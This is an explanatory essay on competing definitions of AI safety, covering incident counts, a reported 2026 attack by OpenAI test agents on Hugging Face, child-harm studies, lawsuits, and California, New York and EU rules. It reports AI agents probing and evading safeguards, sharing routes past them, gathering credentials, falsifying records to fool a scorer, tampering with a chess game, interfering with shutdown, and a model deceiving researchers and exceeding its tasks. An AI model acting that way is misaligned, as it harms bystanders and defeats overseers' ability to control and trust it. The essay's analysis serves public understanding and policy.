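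The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with money from the AI Security Institute. The observatory relies on what users post on the social network X (The News International, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026). Its team collects public reports because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never happens in ordinary use (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, *Scheming in the wild*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of many of the experiments above, and public reports help to answer it.

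Public reports can't provide a rate, however, because nobody knows how many agents were running in June or July. The number of incidents could double just because use doubled. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in the second half of July and probably made people more willing to post about strange behaviour. Users can also mistake a bug for deception. On the other hand, the count misses incidents that nobody noticed or that companies kept to themselves. The observatory calls its picture partial and wants companies to disclose serious incidents.

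### "Warning shot" or engineering failure?

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On this reading, capable agents can now get past technical controls, cooperate without permission and do dangerous things that no person asked for, and models from other developers will soon be able to do the same. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, took a similar view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, adding that this warning shot "might be the last one we get".

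Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to dismiss warnings about AI because the warnings assumed vast computing power could be "magically" obtained, which companies then simply bought.

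Ward's account gives little support to the many headlines that called the agents "rogue". Ward first describes another experiment, in which Palisade told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of runs. Ward writes that the model pursued the objective people had given it by a method they had not blocked, so "nothing malfunctioned". Ward sees the same pattern in the summer's incidents, where every safeguard was something a person could switch off.

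In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins objected to the tone of OpenAI's first announcement, calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI can benefit from describing its models as frighteningly capable. But the independent investigators confirmed the scale of the attack, so the suspicion applies only to how OpenAI presented it.

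OpenAI's own findings provide much of the evidence for the engineering view. Its staff had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. It says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Unsolvable tasks with no safe way to give up made things worse. Many of these failures resemble those in Uber's crash in Tempe.

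The comparison fails in one respect, because the agents in July searched for holes in the safeguards and told each other where to find them. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian does not also try to get past its emergency brake, and the Swiss cheese model assumes that holes line up by chance. OpenAI's security team closed the routes it had found on 5 July, but by 8 July agents in new tests had found others. Standard reliability figures are of little use for such a component, and engineers have to plan as they would for a human attacker.

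The two readings therefore conflict less than the argument over "rogue" suggests. The word is misleading if it implies that the agents had turned against people or broken free of their training, because they were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them. Bostrom's paperclip machine likewise pursues the goal it was given, without malfunctioning. The engineers' explanation shows that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented this accident, while the "warning shot" reading is about whether such precautions will be enough for more capable models. The July attack doesn't show whether they will be, because most of them were missing.

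### The predictions and the evidence

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Games its goal | Constantin reports cheating by all five models in British tests; Højmark and colleagues found later versions of o3 following the grader more closely | Gray Swan measured rates as low as 0.8 per cent; clear instructions reduced cheating sharply in the tests by Kouremetis |
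| Seeks resources and access | Agents in the July attack collected credentials and access because they might prove useful | They worked for a group and sometimes ruined their own runs; other evidence comes largely from invented scenarios |
| Disregards bystanders | About 700 agents attacked an uninvolved company; an agent in a test deleted another team's file | Some agents refused, and a few tried to protect private data |
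| Resists correction | Models interfered with shutdown in Palisade's tests; agents falsified records of their actions | Wording changed the results greatly; the falsified records were meant for an automated scorer |
| Pursues one aim steadily | Agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer | Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer; agents in July took up one another's goals |

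## Do the everyday harms of AI products count as safety problems?

The July attack came out of a company's internal tests. AI products that people can buy also cause harm, sometimes without any fault in the underlying model. Researchers disagree about whether preventing such harm is part of AI safety.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 public reports of AI harming somebody under 18 or plausibly putting them at risk. Of these, 1,143 come from an incident monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest come from two smaller databases. A report qualified if AI played a material part and it gave enough detail to identify the harm and what had failed. The collection covers chatbots and image generators, but also TikTok's recommendations and a robot that knocked over a child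 in a shopping centre.

The researchers coded each incident for the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the failure closest to the harm. The largest group of harms to children, 475 incidents, concerned their dignity and identity, and 447 of those involved sexual images of children or the trade in them. Psychological harm, including compulsive use and self-harm, came second with 409 incidents. Only 85 incidents were coded as physical harm.

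Failures in how people deployed and governed the systems accounted for 779 incidents, or 59 per cent. Misuse accounted for 22 per cent, faults in the model for 15 per cent, and mishandled data for 4 per cent. In one deployment failure, Snap put its chatbot My AI into an app with many young users, where it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

The coders agreed only moderately about failures. They scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. By convention, firm conclusions need a score above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. One of the hardest distinctions for the coders was between breaking a setting's norms and breaking its rules. But both count as deployment failures, so the 59 per cent is probably more reliable than the figures for its parts.

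The study mainly criticises benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that usually score a model's replies one at a time. Some of its cases show what such tests can miss. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so checking how it treats its users would not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

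The third case is that of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after talking for months with a persona on the chatbot service Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule. They recommend evaluating whole conversations, which would partly address this problem.

The study shows that most of the reported harms involve things benchmarks seldom test, but not that the systems were "safe by benchmark". The researchers did not record which company or model was involved in each incident, or how any of the systems had scored on a benchmark. The counts also reflect what journalists, courts and regulators notice. A child's gradual dependence on a chatbot is less likely to make the news than a fake nude picture.

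### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they allege that the chatbot encouraged and even instructed their son to harm himself.

They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely on strict liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was careful. They consider a product defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary customer would expect. This is close to the engineers' idea of safety, but it uses the customer's expectations instead of society's current values.

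In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the motion that led to the order. The motion describes eight of the cases, five of which, including the Raines' case, concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48. More suits followed in October. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

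The parents' allegations are therefore untested. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, but it is much harder to show what would have happened without it, because a suicide seldom has a single cause.

If the parents are right, his death is a safety failure by the engineers' own standard. Engineers have always treated death as the most serious harm, and this case would be new only in that a conversation led to it. A definition of safety that excluded such a case would have to reserve the word for catastrophes or for particular research methods.

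### The concept people profess and the one they apply

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), would count nearly all of these cases as safety problems. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the size or type of harm.

They expect many people in the field to agree with that sentence but not act on it. They explain this by distinguishing a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from an *operative* concept, which they use in practice to sort cases. Suppose a library's rules require a fine for every late book, but the staff only fine people who are more than a week late. The manifest concept of "late" is at least one day past the due date, while the operative concept is at least eight days.

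Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the manifest concept of AI safety, the one people take themselves to be using, is preventing harm in general, while the operative concept, the one that guides what they do, is often preventing catastrophes from future systems. They cite Wikipedia, which defines the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks. They say that in practice researchers often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

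Much of the paper's evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which show what people say they mean by safety. Grant decisions and conference programmes would reveal more about the concept they apply in practice, but the paper has little on either.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of safety would be best. A good one should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that a language model's training text explains both why it writes hate speech and why it gives instructions for making bombs. A field that studied only the bomb instructions would miss the connection. This is a good argument for researchers reading each other's work but a weaker one for a single field, since rust damages both bridges and sculptures and we don't expect engineers and art conservators to belong to the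 same field.

On the second point, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two rank projects the same way, but one considers only catastrophes and the other only projects that use engineering methods. The unrestricted community should prevent the most harm, but this is nearly true by definition, because anybody who ranks projects correctly will do at least as well with more projects to choose from. Real funders might instead favour harms that are easy to count, or split the money evenly to avoid a quarrel. A separate budget for catastrophes may therefore make sense, just as cities fund the fire brigade separately even in years when potholes do more damage.

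Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to a related worry, that work on catastrophes would lose priority. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it wouldn't, but somebody who expects a catastrophe will disagree, and the two sides can't resolve that by defining safety.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened, without taking a side. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against someone weaker. The word has since spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to less severe acts, such as those that are not repeated or not intended.

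Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety and find that, in AI, the term has crept sideways to cover systemic injustice and human extinction. It has also crept downwards from injury and trauma to emotional wellbeing, including distress and overdependence on a chatbot. They count extinction as an expansion, even though safety has always covered deaths, because the worry concerns speculative future machines and because existential risk also covers humanity losing control of its future. Anyone who objects to including bias because it is new to safety therefore has to explain why extinction, which is also new by this standard, should be included.

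How many of the children's incidents count as safety problems depends on the baseline. The 85 cases of physical harm clearly meet it, and the nine of financial or material loss might. Together they make up 7 per cent of the collection. Engineers also count severe psychological injury, so many cases of self-harm and sexual exploitation would probably qualify too. The codes record the type of harm but not its severity, so nobody can work out the full share from them.

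Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the wider meaning. It encourages people to look beyond data and software to the institutions that use them, which is where Jiao and colleagues found most of the failures. It could also improve *safety cases*, a practice that began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. When "safety" can mean many things, the writer has to specify which harms they have reduced and for whom.

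Broadening the meaning of "safety" overloads the term and makes it vague. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also blame this broadening for some of the field's disputes, because researchers who distrust the movements behind concern about existential risk don't want their own work associated with them.

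### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, approached the question by reviewing published research. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic indexes for papers on AI or machine learning that used some form of the words "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening.

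They sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that performs badly because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its decisions. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", included the papers on superintelligence and extinction, as well as work on agents that tamper with their own reward. A later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

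The search terms affected this result. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics and brings in many papers about noisy data, although the reviewers kept only those that cited a need for safe AI as a motivation. The reviewers acknowledge that they left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where much of the writing on extinction appears.

The review is good evidence that academic safety research extends well beyond extinction risk. It is weaker evidence that everyday social harms belong in the field. Its search terms did not include "bias" or "fairness", and the reviewers excluded papers about a single narrow application. A method for coping with mislabelled data is more like the brake on the blade machine than anything in the Almendralejo case.

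Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that fixing today's systems won't help with a superintelligence. She argues that aviation rules grew out of decades of learning from failures, and that AI rules could develop the same way. This is convincing for any harm that leaves people able to learn from it, but not for extinction.

### The case for a narrow word

Yudkowsky wants one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that different problems usually need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, similarly said that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

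A broad definition of "AI safety" can also hide disagreement. Two officials may both support AI safety and not discover until they have to divide a budget that one wants to stop machines from taking over and the other wants to stop unfair lending.

Another worry is political. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, reported a fear that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI", which would draw work on bioweapons into disputes over content moderation. Krueger says the Trump administration did come to treat "safety" as a left-wing cause. That doesn't show that the wider meaning was responsible, since a government that opposed regulating AI would have had other reasons to dislike the word.

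Some everyday harms also worry people in both parties. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that this was true of harm to young people's mental health and fraud against older people. In October 2026 eight states, seven of them reliably Republican in presidential elections, sued OpenAI over harms to children and other users.

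Those lawsuits also illustrate the narrow side's objection to grouping such different harms together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. As evidence, they cite encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A long list helps a lawyer prove that a company misled its customers, but it is little use to an engineer, because bad tax advice and agents that break out of a test need almost entirely different fixes.

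Albergotti argues by comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it to also prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. This is a sensible reason to divide the work between organisations. But even people who want narrower terms would draw the line in different places. Limiting safety to physical harm would still include Adam Raine's death, whereas Yudkowsky wants a separate name for preventing extinction.

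The two sides also disagree about the term's history. Nelson says "AI safety" always had a broad meaning and that other people are trying to narrow it. Yudkowsky guesses that bias researchers are broadening it to stop efforts to prevent extinction, but Albergotti's article contains no evidence for that motive. If Krueger's account of the name is right, people worried about superintelligence deliberately chose a broad phrase, so they have little basis for objecting when others use it broadly.

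### A biased hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. It shortlists 100 of 500 men but only 60 of 500 equally qualified women, because it learned from the records of managers who preferred men. The table compares this tool with a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide.

| What "safety" covers | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that encourages suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment | Usually no | Yes |
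| Accidents, as Amodei and colleagues defined them in 2016 | Yes, if the designers did not expect the bias | Yes, if the designers did not expect it |
| All harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophes from future systems | No | No |
| Problems that people tackle with safety-engineering methods | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |
| Physical harm, as in the comparison by Albergotti | No | Yes |

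The 2016 definition gives the oddest result. It counts the bias as an accident when the employer buys the software, but not once an auditor has reported it and the employer keeps using the software, even though the women are no better off. Fearnley and Habli cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which lists discriminatory hiring algorithms alongside self-driving car crashes as "accidental harms".

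Even the widest definition leaves out part of the problem. Under the Safety Conception, correcting the software so that it shortlists women fairly is safety work, but compensating the women it has already rejected is a matter of justice. Explaining the decision to them may be valuable whether or not it prevents any harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude much of the debate about who should have the power to make such decisions. They think these limits keep their definition from being trivial, which partly answers Tasioulas.

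Defining safety research by its methods would divide the work differently again. An engineer running a hazard analysis on the software would be doing safety research, but a philosopher working out what makes a shortlist fair would not, even though the engineer needs some answer to the philosopher's question before starting.

### What hangs on the label

None of these definitions changes what happened to the rejected applicants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the "safety" label matters indirectly, because it influences what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get money and which experts governments consult.

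In their best example, two teams run the same experiment on a current model, but only one presents it as a step towards controlling future systems. If a funder counts only catastrophic risk as safety, that team has the advantage, although its results are no better. Conversely, Yudkowsky worries that money and attention intended for preventing extinction will go to other work because applications for both use the same words.

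If Jiao and colleagues are even roughly right about where the failures lie, people who know only about models could prevent only a minority of the reported harms to children. Preventing the rest requires people who understand schools, app design and adolescent psychology, and a government that thinks of safety as a property of models may not consult them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Merging teams could spread their knowledge but could also leave the smaller group with less influence. Fearnley and Habli think some division between fields is worth keeping because it makes clear who is responsible for what.

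Each side also argues that the other's definition helps companies "safetywash", or pass themselves off as safer than they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective rules for its current products. Fearnley and Habli cite the danger that a loose definition lets a company present any general improvement in its models as progress on safety. Both seem possible, and both become harder when a company has to name the harm it claims to have reduced and show its evidence.

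## How do laws, public institutes and companies define safety?

Legislators have mostly avoided defining "safety". California's and New York's laws on advanced AI don't define the word by itself, and neither does the European Union's AI Act, which defines 68 other terms. All three laws define particular kinds of risk and event and attach duties to them. Whether a harm counts under them therefore depends on how many people it affects, how much it costs and how it comes about.

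### California: more than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by both size and kind. The risk must be that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

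- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item covers the paperclip maximiser. Grey goo is harder to place because a swarm of tiny machines isn't obviously one of the four kinds of weapon.

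Because a risk has to meet both conditions, some very deadly accidents fall outside the definition. If a frontier model used in a hospital recommended the wrong dose of a drug and 200 patients died, the deaths would be four times the threshold. But the error would not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or murder, and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. The definition also requires a "single incident", which excludes other cases. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year through separate conversations, a court would probably see 60 incidents with one death each. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the law targets catastrophic risk, not bias, misinformation or privacy.

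Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", which has a much lower threshold. One death or injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over a model, or from somebody stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. Even if nobody is harmed, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

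The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### New York: the same risk, a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, its threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the Act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

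The biggest remaining difference from California's law is the reporting deadline. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a market panic could cause many billions of dollars in losses without reaching the threshold.

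Neither state sets a maximum level of risk, so developers decide which risks are, in the engineers' terms, acceptable. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, but vaguer rules are harder to break. A developer can also change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

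Both states exempt the incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public will learn little from them. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the two states' AI laws possible "prime targets" of President Trump's order against such laws.

### The European Union: one death is enough

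The EU's AI Act adopts the engineers' definition of risk in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

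One death is therefore enough to make an incident serious, but an incident can also be serious without injuring anybody. The hiring tool that shortlists too few women could qualify if it breaks EU discrimination law, although it would fall far below California's threshold.

The Act's closest equivalent to catastrophic risk is "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The EU presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice (reproduced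 in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

Reporting deadlines depend on the type of system. Providers of systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as hiring software, have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law across several countries, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system. In July 2026, however, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment deferred the dates for high-risk systems and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers,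 according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which they can meet by following the voluntary code of practice. The code gives them 2 days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Harm to health includes mental harm. The code also adds cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list of serious incidents, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

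### Incident or hazard?

The OECD defines an AI *incident* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led to harm, and an AI *hazard* as one that could plausibly have led to harm or could still do so. The EU code has a similar term, "near miss", for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't.

The distinction between a hazard and an incident can be hard to apply. The monitor's entry on the July attack, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, labels it a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, but also describes unauthorised access and breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal. If the loss of private data and credentials counts as harm, the attack was an incident. An AI system generated both the label and the explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official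 view.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks to national security and on crime. The institute would study how people might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the new name was partly meant to signal that it had never done much work on those two subjects.

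The institute's new name does not match Lin and colleagues' distinction between deliberate attacks and unintended harm, because the institute still tests whether models can copy themselves and funds the observatory that counts losses of control. Both activities concern systems doing things that nobody intended.

In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for dangers involving weapons and cyberattacks. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation and promised to help American companies innovate, whereas Kyle had talked about crime and national security. The two governments dropped the word "safety" for partly different reasons, and Krueger's explanation, that it had come to sound left-wing, fits the American case better.

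The international summits also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The report that grew out of Bletchley is still called the *International AI Safety Report*. Lin and colleagues point out that its 2025 edition used "safety" to include preventing people from using AI for "nefarious purposes". That includes much of what the British government, which sponsored the report's creation, now calls security.

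### What stops a company from releasing a model?

The company frameworks that American states now enforce began as voluntary promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's.

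OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and requires adequate safeguards before release. It rates the capability "Critical" if the model could open up new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development too. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks and left it to its usage rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, started from a similar idea of catastrophe. By 2025 its main thresholds were the ability to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic can still release a model that reaches a threshold. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections. In February 2026 the company dropped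 its promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that a pause by one developer would do little good while competitors carried on.

OpenAI and Anthropic took different public positions that summer on whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A week later, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei's essay arguing for a slower industry came out the following month.

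OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, when the run met new safety and security requirements. OpenAI introduced an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September. The test can block even internal use of a model.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels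 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short in alignment tests.

The model failed because of how it behaved, whereas the framework's tracked categories describe what a model can do. These faults aren't measured in deaths or money, so in practice OpenAI's standard for release was wider than its list of catastrophes. An engineer would find this sensible, since people can't rely on a component that ignores its limits, whatever the worst outcome might be.

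The decision also depended on OpenAI's own judgement. Neither state's law requires a model to pass an alignment test, and neither would have stopped OpenAI from setting a lower standard. OpenAI also lost little by holding back, because it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. That model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the extra work was worthwhile. The standard would face a harder test if a model failed it when OpenAI had no replacement nearly ready.

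### Four cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to four cases. In the first, one person dies after following a chatbot's advice. In the second, an agent deletes a company's customer database, at a cost of $2 million. The third is the attack on Hugging Face. In the fourth, a frontier model gives somebody expert help in making a pathogen that kills 5,000 people.

| Definition | Death after chatbot advice | Deleted database | Hugging Face attack | AI-assisted epidemic |
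|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California and New York) | No | No | No, judging by the actual damage | Yes |
| Critical safety incident (California and New York) | Only if bad advice counts as loss of control | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Serious incident (EU) | Yes | Only if it counts as serious harm to property | Arguable; the code of practice lists cyberattacks | Yes |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Not from one death; possibly from a pattern across many users | No | Probably, as a sign of what such models can do | Yes |
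| Incident or hazard (OECD) | Incident | Incident | Hazard by the automated label; incident if stolen data is harm | Incident |
| Severe harm (OpenAI, 2025) | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the epidemic meets every definition, and only if it is large enough. An outbreak that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law, but it would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework and would meet that definition only if it also did enormous economic damage.

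The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case to classify. In California it would have to qualify as deception of the developer. The agents did falsify records of their actions, but they did so to fool an automated scorer, which a lawyer could argue is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. The company would also find it awkward to call the attack a "warning shot" while denying that it showed a higher catastrophic risk.

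If the attack did qualify, the reporting deadlines would have differed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from that day, a report would have been due on 25 July under the EU code and on 4 August in California. New York's rule was not in force, but it would have required a report by 23 July.

The European Commission may settle part of the question. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes from internal tests. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's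 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such tests, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. That argument fits the internal research model behind most of the July attack, but it is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling that model when agents running on it joined the attack.

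### Which laws cover the smaller harms?

A single suicide, a fake nude picture, a biased shortlist and a deleted database fall below every threshold for catastrophic harm, but they are still legal matters. Under New York's act, its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights.

Families can bring product liability claims over deaths linked to chatbots, as Adam Raine's parents are doing. States are also writing narrower rules. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. One of these bills, SB 243, which California passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

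The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Discrimination law applies to employers whether a manager or a program draws up the shortlist. The company that lost its database would probably have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may limit how much it can recover.

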